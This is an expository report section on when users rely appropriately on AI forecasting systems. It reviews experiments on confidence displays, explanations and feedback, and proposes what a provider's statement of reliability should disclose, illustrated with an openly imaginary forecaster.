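Splitting a forecast into scenarios carries another risk. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports that people judge an outcome less likely when they see several separate probabilities for it instead of the total. This happened only among people who didn't mention the total when explaining their answer. An AI forecaster might give a government a 60% chance of falling, split into 25% for a lost vote, 20% for a resignation and 15% for an early election. If it doesn't also print the 60%, some readers may conclude that the government will probably survive.

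## What leads users to rely on an AI forecast as much as it deserves?

A user who correctly reads a 70% forecast still has to decide how much to trust it. Researchers call reliance on an AI appropriate if people accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. One well-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine without checking, which leads people to follow wrong recommendations and overlook problems the machine didn't flag.

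### Measuring reliance

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. A user sees each answer and either accepts it or gives the opposite one.

| User | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | User's own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 66 |
| Wary | 60% | 60% | 54 |
| Selective | 90% | 40% | 81 |

The wary user accepts 9 fewer wrong answers than the trusting user but also rejects 21 more right ones, and so ends up with 12 fewer correct answers. Lowering trust equally on every question helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. The selective user does best because they accept right answers much more often than wrong ones.

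Forecasts need a different measure, because one outcome doesn't make an 80% forecast right or wrong. Let *u* be the user's own probability, *a* the AI's, and *w* the share of the distance that the user moves towards the AI. The user's final forecast is *u* + *w*(*a* − *u*). Over a run of questions with outcomes *y*, the weight that gives the best Brier score is

$$w^*=\frac{\sum (a-u)(y-u)}{\sum (a-u)^2}.$$

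For example, if the user always forecasts 50%, the AI always forecasts 80% and 70% of the events happen, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. A user who copies the 80% relies on the AI too much, and one who moves only to 60% relies on it too little. The best weight can be high for questions about inflation and close to zero for questions about coups, so users also have to vary how much they rely on the AI by type of question.

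### How far people move towards AI advice

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how people revise a probability after hearing from an AI. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the workings behind the AI's advice.) Each of 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person in each was over 21. They then saw whether the AI judged the person "more likely" to be over or under 21, and could change their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a bonus.

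The AI was right 76.3% of the time. The participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases and their final ones in 66.2%. The advice helped, but about nine in ten participants would have done better by always adopting the AI's verdict.

How much participants changed their estimates depended on their first estimates. The last column of this table gives what Bayes' theorem implies if we take the first estimate at face value and the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's.

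| First estimate | AI's verdict | Average final estimate | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

The AI classified as over 21 about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so an answer of "over 21" should multiply the odds by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. People who were unsure changed their estimates about a third as much as they should have. Those who were nearly certain changed theirs much more than Bayes' theorem implies, though this may have been sensible, since many of their first estimates were probably overconfident. When the AI's answer matched the view of someone who was already nearly certain, that person's estimate hardly changed.

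*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to real forecasting. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles and the month's migrant arrivals by sea in the Mediterranean. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant. One group's assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster, and another's was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

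Participants who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the biased one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between the two was not significant, although the biased assistant's own predictions were worse on all six questions. Its direct estimate of migrant arrivals, for example, was nearly six times the true number, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

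One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant happened to push their guesses up towards the true value. Without that question, the good assistant lowered error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference, but the researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the data.

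A lower error also doesn't establish that people relied on the assistants appropriately, since even a poor estimate can beat an unaided guess on unfamiliar quantities. The experiment had no group without an AI, so some of the gap could come from the control group's weaker model doing harm, though Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely. The biased assistant may also have hurt the group even where it helped individuals, because errors that everyone takes from the same assistant don't cancel out. With the Bitcoin question left out, the median forecasts of the people who used it had nearly twice the error of the control group's medians (0.28 against 0.15 on a standardised scale). With all six questions included, the control group's medians had the larger error.

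### General warnings

A warning that an AI can be wrong applies equally to its good and bad answers. Unless the warning prompts people to look for signs of error, it can only turn the trusting user in the first table into the wary one.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested a more specific warning on 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. Beforehand, some received only basic information, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

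The warning had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system once the analysis controlled for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI. It did affect the case-by-case ratings, compared with those of the group that received the least information. But Ventura and colleagues also tested whether the warning affected how closely those ratings matched six measures of the AI's performance. The effect was significant for only three of the measures for ratings of trust, and four for ratings of estimated accuracy. Whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

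The cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. There were five sets of 15 cases, with different error rates. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because sets with different error rates would produce different gaps even if everyone gave identical ratings. For the ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

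Telling people how accurate an AI is overall may do no better. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and in every round repeated its success rates for people over and under 21. These participants' final answers were no more accurate than the other half's, and both groups revised their estimates in much the same way. Afterwards, those who had been told the AI's accuracy put it at 68% on average, and the others put it at 67%.

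A warning can help users be selective if it applies to only some forecasts. For example, "This system has no record on questions about coups" gives users a reason to treat those forecasts differently, whereas "This system can make mistakes" applies to every forecast.

### Confidence for each case

Many AI tools show a confidence level with each answer. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) measured how this affects what people believe and, separately, what they do. Before participants had seen how accurate the model was, its stated confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much they believed its predictions. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether they agreed with the model or switched to its answer, and neither of these last two effects was significant.

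Even if people act on an AI's stated confidence, their decisions may not improve. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases the AI did. Rejecting doubtful advice helps only if the user has a better alternative. Users of a forecasting system may have one, since they can often use a base rate or a market price.

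*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot confidence displays on 5,151 people. Each person saw one question and answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as the advice to water a snake plant every day. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a source, some combination of these, or nothing. People rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

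The displays had small effects on first impressions. Answers marked as high-confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, against 3.62 for low-confidence ones. Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of display had no significant effect on their trust, while correctness had a very large one. Trust rose by only 0.5 points on average after a correct answer but fell by 1.4 after a wrong one, and it fell most when the wrong answer was marked as high-confidence. The experiment measured opinions after a single answer, so it can't show whether people would have acted differently.

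In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer.

Forecasting systems should not understate their confidence, even though people punish confident errors so heavily that Warren and colleagues suggest chatbots should err in that direction. If a calibrated system gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them won't happen. If its makers lower the forecasts to 80% to avoid blame, the system is no longer calibrated, and a user who should act when the chance is above 85% will wrongly hold back.

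More detailed displays don't necessarily help either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the less certain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

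| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 31 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 30 | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 31 | 65% |

Shading the words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people trusted it more without becoming more selective. Neither accuracy nor the gaps differed significantly. Scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that language models' overconfidence may have limited the value of all three displays.

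The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much appropriate reliance depends on the quality of the signal. It used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses one and places it on a board the person can't see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had placed the right piece. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all.

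The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and had the AI express doubt on turns when they knew it was wrong. People's acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while they still accepted 74% of correct ones. But no real system can identify exactly when it is wrong. When the researchers instead based the doubts on the AI's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors only slightly better than chance, the doubts could do more harm than good.

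Users of an AI forecaster need both a probability and a sign of whether the system is good at that kind of question. Evaluators can test the sign by checking whether the forecasts marked as doubtful are less accurate, relative to a base rate or market price for the same questions.

Even a sound measure of uncertainty can fail if users misread it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 nurses and shift planners at a German hospital. The participants used charts that forecast, up to 30 days ahead, how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed a single line, and another added a shaded 95% range with a button that explained it.

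Participants could find the days that needed more or fewer staff, with or without the range. They scored at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means finding all the right days and no wrong ones. When asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, they scored only 0.38 and 0.31. Adding the range lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Most participants couldn't tell which forecasts were uncertain, though lower confidence would be appropriate if they had learned that some were. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed moderate effects on performance.

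### Longer explanations

AI forecasters often support a number with pages of reasoning. FutureSearch's forecaster cited 212 sources for its 7% forecast on respiratory infections. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people judge an answer. The 301 participants saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

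The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78% on the measure of discrimination that the Michigan team used for the sepsis model, where guessing gives 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60%, and they also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Some explanations were about 100 words long, while others were little more than "I am not sure that the answer is A". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

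Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped people judge which answers to believe. The researchers estimated this afterwards by selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in those cases. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

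Explaining the scheduling advice had little effect on how often planners in the German hospital accepted it. They accepted an average of 4.4 of six suggestions without reasons and 4.5 with them. Eye tracking showed that when planners were given reasons, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the shift plan, where they would have found a mistake.

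Some explanations do help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied trivia tournaments in which experts worked with AI teammates, and found that explanations citing specific clues in the question led teams to abandon wrong answers 12% more often. An equivalent explanation for a forecast would name the base rate, the most important recent event and what would change the number. A reader can check these more easily than 212 sources.

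### Making an estimate before seeing the AI's

Asking users to commit to their own answer first makes it harder to adopt the AI's without thinking. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance and sometimes improved results. But it can also make people stick to their first answer. Participants in the face experiment always gave their own estimate first, and on average they used the AI too little. No group saw the advice straight away, so it's unclear whether committing first was the cause.

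The trivia tournaments, which involved 16 AI systems and 23 experienced players in nine teams, used the same order. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Teams mostly relied on the AI answers appropriately. They passed up a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7%.

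Teams did much worse when an AI repeated their mistake. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. When humans and AI disagreed, using the AIs' stated confidence to choose between their answers did about as well as chance. In one case, an AI was 90% confident that the answer was Willy Wonka, but the correct answer was Christ.

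A user who thinks a ceasefire is likely may feel much more certain after finding that two AI forecasters agree with them. But if the user and both forecasters relied on the same news reports, their agreement adds little evidence.

An AI's confidence can also affect how confident people are in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the AI's, even after they had stopped using it. Feedback on their results only partly corrected this. The paper also reviews a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to use the AI too little. Writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's forecast protects it from the AI's influence but doesn't make it more accurate.

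For forecasts, committing first also creates a record of *u*, the user's own probability. Without that record, nobody can calculate how much weight the AI's forecasts deserved or how much the user gave them.

### Feedback on past forecasts

People respond more strongly to accuracy they have observed than to accuracy they have been told about. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted its answers than its stated confidence did. In the chatbot experiment, correctness also had a stronger effect than any display.

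Seeing more cases doesn't teach people how much to rely on an AI if they never learn the outcomes. Participants in the skin-lesion study never saw the true diagnoses, and their trust came no closer to the AI's actual performance over 15 cases. In the face experiment, participants moved to the next photograph after each answer without learning whether they were right, and their use of the advice didn't improve over 160 rounds.

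The trivia players learned how well their AIs were doing as they played, and the share of final answers that were wrong fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. They could also mute an AI to stop it from answering one type of question on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained from this, and together the teams captured 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have brought, although they usually muted an AI later than they should have. The results are encouraging, but Gor and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from choosing better AI teammates.

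People learn how far to trust a forecasting system much more slowly than they would with a system that answers quiz questions. Someone who checks one 80% forecast a month would need more than 11 years to collect the 137 forecasts needed to reliably detect a ten-point gap between the stated probability and how often the events happen, and the developers would have replaced the system many times by then. A single surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, whereas a wrong quiz answer is a definite mistake, so a user who relies on the system much less after every surprise will end up trusting a good system too little.

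The hospital study tried to address this by showing users the system's past forecasts beside what actually happened. Adding this view to the shaded ranges raised decision confidence from 3.94 to 4.44, but the change was not significant. Participants found more of the days with the most uncertain forecasts, but their score for finding the most certain ones fell slightly. They always saw this view last, so practice could explain the improvement. The view also covered only a week and a half of the previous month.

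Users could also practise on questions that have already resolved. For each one, they would write down their own probability, see the system's, revise, and then learn the outcome. An hour of this could give them more feedback than several years of ordinary use. The system's forecasts should come from a live record, because leakage in a backtest would teach users to trust the system too much. The questions should be obscure enough that users don't remember the answers.

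Even then, practice gives only a rough guide. In the earlier example, where the best weight was two-thirds, a user could estimate it from 100 independent questions only to within about 0.3 in either direction. The user could learn that the system deserves substantial weight, but would need a much larger record, pooled across many users, to learn how that weight differs between questions about inflation and questions about coups. None of these experiments followed users of an AI forecaster long enough to see whether their reliance improved as its forecasts resolved.

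## What should a statement of reliability contain?

Few users can collect a long enough record themselves, so most depend on the provider's account of how its forecasts have performed. A single accuracy figure can be true and still mislead them in several ways, so the provider should also disclose the information that would prevent each one.

| How a true claim can mislead | What to disclose |
|---|---|
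| The test questions were easier than the user's, or about other subjects | The kinds of question tested, and who chose them |
| The system answered shortly before the outcome | The horizon of each group of forecasts |
| Information about the outcomes leaked into a backtest | Whether the test was live, and its dates |
| The system was lucky | The number of resolved questions, counting those about the same event once |
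| Errors in different subjects cancelled out | Calibration with its margin of error, by subject area and horizon |
| Any forecaster would have done well | The score of a simple baseline on the same questions |
| The provider has since changed the system | The version tested and the version in use |
| The system answers questions it has no basis for answering | The cases in which it should give no forecast |

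An impressive comparison between forecasters can depend on very few events. According to Fortune (2026), much of the accuracy advantage that the prediction market Kalshi has over other forecasters comes from one US Federal Reserve meeting in September 2024.

The provider should also decide, before it sees the results, which questions count as similar. A forecast of Turkish inflation could belong with forecasts about inflation, about Turkey or about the economy in general, and a provider that chooses afterwards can pick whichever group has the best record.

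### Likelihood and strength of evidence

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, keeps the probability of an event separate from the quality of the evidence behind it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. One is the likelihood scale described earlier, on which "likely" means at least 66%. The other is confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, report authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both but isn't a probability, so an author can write that an event is "very unlikely" with high confidence.

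The guidance also limits when authors may give a probability. For a single event, they should give one only if their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they describe the evidence without giving a probability or a confidence level. They may not use "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33–66%, to express ignorance.

Suppose a forecasting system gives a 60% chance that inflation will fall next month and a 60% chance that two countries at war will sign a peace treaty within two years. It has 400 scored forecasts like the first and none like the second. Under the IPCC's rules, the system could report the first forecast as 60%, but for the second it would probably have to describe the weak evidence instead of giving a probability.

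Someone who had to bet today and knew nothing else might treat the two forecasts alike, but the difference matters once the user learns more. If a well-informed friend puts both events at 30%, the user has good reason to stay near 60% on inflation but might reasonably move to 45% on the treaty. The untested treaty forecast also gives the user more reason to wait or to pay for further research.

Even experts find it hard to keep the likelihood and confidence scales separate. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed scientists who contribute to the panel's reports. The scientists gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with medium rather than high confidence, although the guidance defines each term by a fixed range. In earlier interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some IPCC authors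 treated the two scales as interchangeable.

A forecasting system can avoid some of this confusion by giving the number of similar forecasts, such as "400" or "none", instead of a confidence level. The IPCC also bases confidence on agreement, which is less useful here because AI forecasters often read the same news.

### A worked example

Heron is an imaginary AI forecaster, and all the numbers about it in this section are invented. Its publicity reads: "Heron is right 76% of the time and matches the world's best forecasters." Since 30% of its test questions resolved "yes", answering "no" to every question would have been right 70% of the time.

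Beside the inflation forecast, users would see two sentences:

> Heron gave 400 earlier events like this one a chance of 50–70%, and 59% of them happened. Allowing for luck, the long-run rate is probably between 54% and 64%.

Beside the treaty forecast, they would see:

> Heron has no scored forecasts about peace treaties, or about anything more than a year away. Treat this 60% as an untested estimate.

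The statement would link to a fuller table covering live forecasts that version 4 of Heron made between January and October 2026. The forecasts in the 50–70% range average 60% in every row.

| Kind of question | Resolved | Given 50–70% | Share of those that happened (95% interval) | Heron's Brier score | Base rate's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic data, up to 3 months ahead | 1,200 | 400 | 59% (54–64%) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
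| Elections, up to 3 months ahead | 150 | 40 | 70% (56–84%) | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Economic data, 3–9 months ahead | 200 | 60 | 45% (32–58%) | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Wars and treaties | 0 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Anything over a year ahead | 0 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Three notes would go with the table:

- **Comparison with people:** Professional forecasters answered 60 of the short-range economic questions on the same days. Heron's Brier score was 0.01 worse than theirs, with a 95% interval from 0.05 worse to 0.03 better.
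- **Version:** Users currently get version 4, the one tested.
- **No forecast:** Heron declines questions that nobody could resolve.

The claim that Heron matches the best forecasters therefore rests on 60 questions, which are too few to rule out that it is much worse. The third row matters more to users. It shows that on economic questions more than three months ahead, Heron is overconfident in this range and scores worse than the base rate. Someone who asks about next summer's unemployment should see this beside the forecast, without having to open the table.

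### When to give no forecast

A system should decline a question that has no answer, or ask the user to reword one that is too vague to resolve. Phan and colleagues admitted that FiveThirtyNine cannot do this.

A clear question on which the system has no record is harder to handle. Users may trust a number too much even when it is labelled "untested estimate". But users who get no number will probably guess, or ask a chatbot that always answers, and the untested forecast might have been better than either. A reasonable compromise is to show the base rate first, if there is one, and the system's own forecast only to users who ask for it. Where the system's record is worse than the base rate's, as in Heron's third row, the provider should show the base rate instead of the forecast until it has fixed the problem.

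The IPCC's guidance gives an example of what to say instead of a number. When scientists understand a process poorly, authors are to explain the factors that govern it and, if it could move in either direction, what would lead to each. For the treaty, a system could list what has to happen before the two sides sign.

Declining questions can also make a system's record look better than it is. Suppose a system scores 0.08 on 100 easy questions and 0.24 on 100 hard ones, for an average of 0.16. If it declines all the hard ones, its published score falls to 0.08 although none of its forecasts has improved. The provider should therefore publish the share of questions the system declines. It should also keep a sealed forecast for each declined question that can resolve, and score it later. If the sealed forecasts beat the base rate, the system is declining too often, and the provider has a record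 for those questions.

### What providers publish now

Polymarket's accuracy page most prominently displays its hit rates, 98.5% four hours before resolution and 90.1% a month before. It also gives a Brier score of 0.0627, a chart of expected against actual frequencies, and the share of markets that resolved "no", 73.8%. Readers can use that share to work out two baselines. Always answering "no" would have a hit rate of 73.8%, and always forecasting a 26.2% chance of "yes" would have a Brier score of about 0.193. Polymarket clearly does better than both.

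The page breaks down Brier scores by trading volume but not by subject. A student project, *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, found final Brier scores of 0.080 for economic indicators, 0.130 for film awards and 0.199 for NBA basketball games. The overall score of 0.0627 would therefore give someone looking up a basketball game a far too favourable impression of the forecast's reliability.

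Even accuracy scores broken down by trading volume can be hard to interpret without the list of questions. Marginal Revolution reports that Polymarket's largest markets had a Brier score of 0.0159 a day before resolution and 0.0256 twelve hours before. Forecasts normally improve as the outcome approaches, but the later score is higher, and so worse, which may mean that the two figures cover different sets of markets.

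Many people see Polymarket's probabilities outside Polymarket itself. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a partnership with Dow Jones puts them in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*. A short statement of reliability would have to appear beside each number to reach those readers.

Metaculus's public track record lets visitors select a subject, and scores can differ widely between subjects. In early 2023, the crowd's Brier score over the whole life of each question was 0.126 for all questions and 0.237 for those about AI, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. For its tests of AI models, Metaculus publishes the code and instructions and uses live questions. It counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast, to limit the effects of ageing.

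A ranking by average skill can't show how far to trust an AI that calls a risk "improbable enough to ignore safely", because judging forecasts of rare events requires a long record of those forecasts alone. Metaculus nevertheless claims that these tests show how far to trust such an AI.

AI forecasting companies often cite their profits. Astral Codex Ten describes one founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Such profits suggest skill, but a trader can choose only the few most mispriced contracts, whereas a forecasting service has to answer the questions its users ask. Tournament results can be selective too. An AI from the company Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, but one of its bots was about 40th partway through the summer cup.

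Independent benchmarks give better evidence, but outsiders often can't identify or examine the systems tested. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had matched superforecasters, entries from Torchcast, which describes its method as proprietary, held the top three places on the institute's preliminary leaderboard. An anonymous entry had also outscored the superforecasters on market questions. A customer can't check whether the product on sale is the system that earned the score.

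Some makers disclose unflattering results. *AIA Forecaster* states in its summary that the system lags slightly behind the market on the harder questions and that its live sample is "modest". World Monitor, which publishes its own forecasts, includes sample sizes, voided questions and calibration groups in its scorecard. It also disclosed that an audit in October 2026 had found a fault in its scoring, which sometimes replaced a forecast's first probability with a later one. Later forecasts can draw on more news, so this fault would tend to make a record look better than it was.

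The makers of a forecasting system may not know how reliable it is. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 people who had won prizes for their forecasting bots. These builders struggled to tell how well their bots were doing, tested them piecemeal, and often added complexity that didn't help.

### The precedent of medical labels

Hospitals have tried giving users a one-page summary of a predictive model. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a "Model Facts" label to tell clinicians when to use a model's output and when not to. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, the labels used at Duke University's health system include the model's name, location and version, how it calculates risk, how well it performed in validation, directions for use, and warnings.

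The warnings in a statement of reliability can matter more than the accuracy figures. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a fact sheet for a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. The sheet warns staff not to use the model to decide who gets intensive care. An earlier model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, but this was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Denying them that care because of their low predicted risk could have killed them. A statement of reliability for a forecasting system needs a similar warning wherever acting on a forecast would change the outcome.

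The United States later required similar information for predictive tools in certified health software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares these "model cards" to nutrition labels and says they include the intended use, the target patients, known risks and the process of external validation. But in December 2025, the federal health technology office proposed dropping the requirement (MedCity News, 2025). The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software and revise seven. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

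Direct evidence on whether clinicians read such labels is hard to find. In the interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants thought clinicians might ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it was hard to locate or poorly structured. The participants wanted it in the software and always available. These opinions don't measure what people read, but they support putting two sentences beside each forecast instead of relying on a separate page.

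### Audits and incentives

A company that sells forecasts has reasons to leave things out of its statement of reliability. If it charges by the question, it may lose a sale whenever it declines to answer one. A provider that prints "no scored forecasts" also looks worse than a rival that prints only a hit rate. Large customers and newspapers could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every provider to fill in the same table.

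Competitors have a motive to find faults, but also to choose tests they expect to win. Karvetski of Good Judgment, for example, tested Polymarket on central bank decisions, a subject on which superforecasters already had a strong record. Outsiders with nothing to sell are better placed to run fair tests, if they can get the data. Calibration City, a project described on the charitable funding site Manifund, has compared forecasts with outcomes in over 130,000 markets on four platforms. Its makers want users to be able to check, for instance, how often a market at 90 cents with fewer than 2,000 shares traded is wrong.

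That kind of audit works because market prices are public. The forecasts that an AI company sells are usually private, so an auditor would need a procedure like this:

1. The provider sends the auditor every forecast when it makes it, with the time and the system version.
2. The auditor also buys forecasts under other names, in case the provider takes more care over those it expects the auditor to score.
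3. People who haven't seen the forecasts decide how each question resolved.
4. The auditor publishes all the results, including declined and voided questions, without needing the provider's approval.

A cheaper method is for the provider to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast, a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the forecast later. But a provider could publish fingerprints for 20 versions of its system and reveal only the forecasts from the best one, so the auditor still needs the complete list. Customers or a common fund should choose and pay the auditor, because an auditor that the provider can replace has a reason to be lenient.

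### Testing the statement

A statement of reliability works if people who read it can predict where the system will fail. Evaluators could measure this with a method Gor and colleagues used in trivia tournaments, comparing teams' decisions to mute an AI with the best decisions possible in hindsight. Only 9% of the teams' decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. Those players had to learn from their AI's mistakes, but a good statement should help users before they have seen any.

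To test Heron's statement, researchers could show people a mix of questions, each with Heron's forecast and the base rate, and ask which number they would rely on. One group would see the publicity sentence, another the two-sentence version, and another the full table, while a control group would see no statement. The researchers would score each choice by the average Brier score of the chosen method, forecast or base rate, on that kind of question, rather than by the outcome of the single question.

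Suppose half the questions are about economic data up to three months ahead and half are about data three to nine months ahead. Always relying on Heron scores 0.19, and always relying on the base rate scores 0.21. Using Heron for the near questions and the base rate for the later ones does better, scoring 0.18. People who make the better choice 80% of the time for both kinds score 0.188, which is only a fifth of the possible improvement over always relying on Heron. At 70% they score 0.192, worse than if they had always relied on it. The statement has to help readers score better than they would by always relying on Heron, so it isn't enough for them to find it clear or to answer questions about it correctly.
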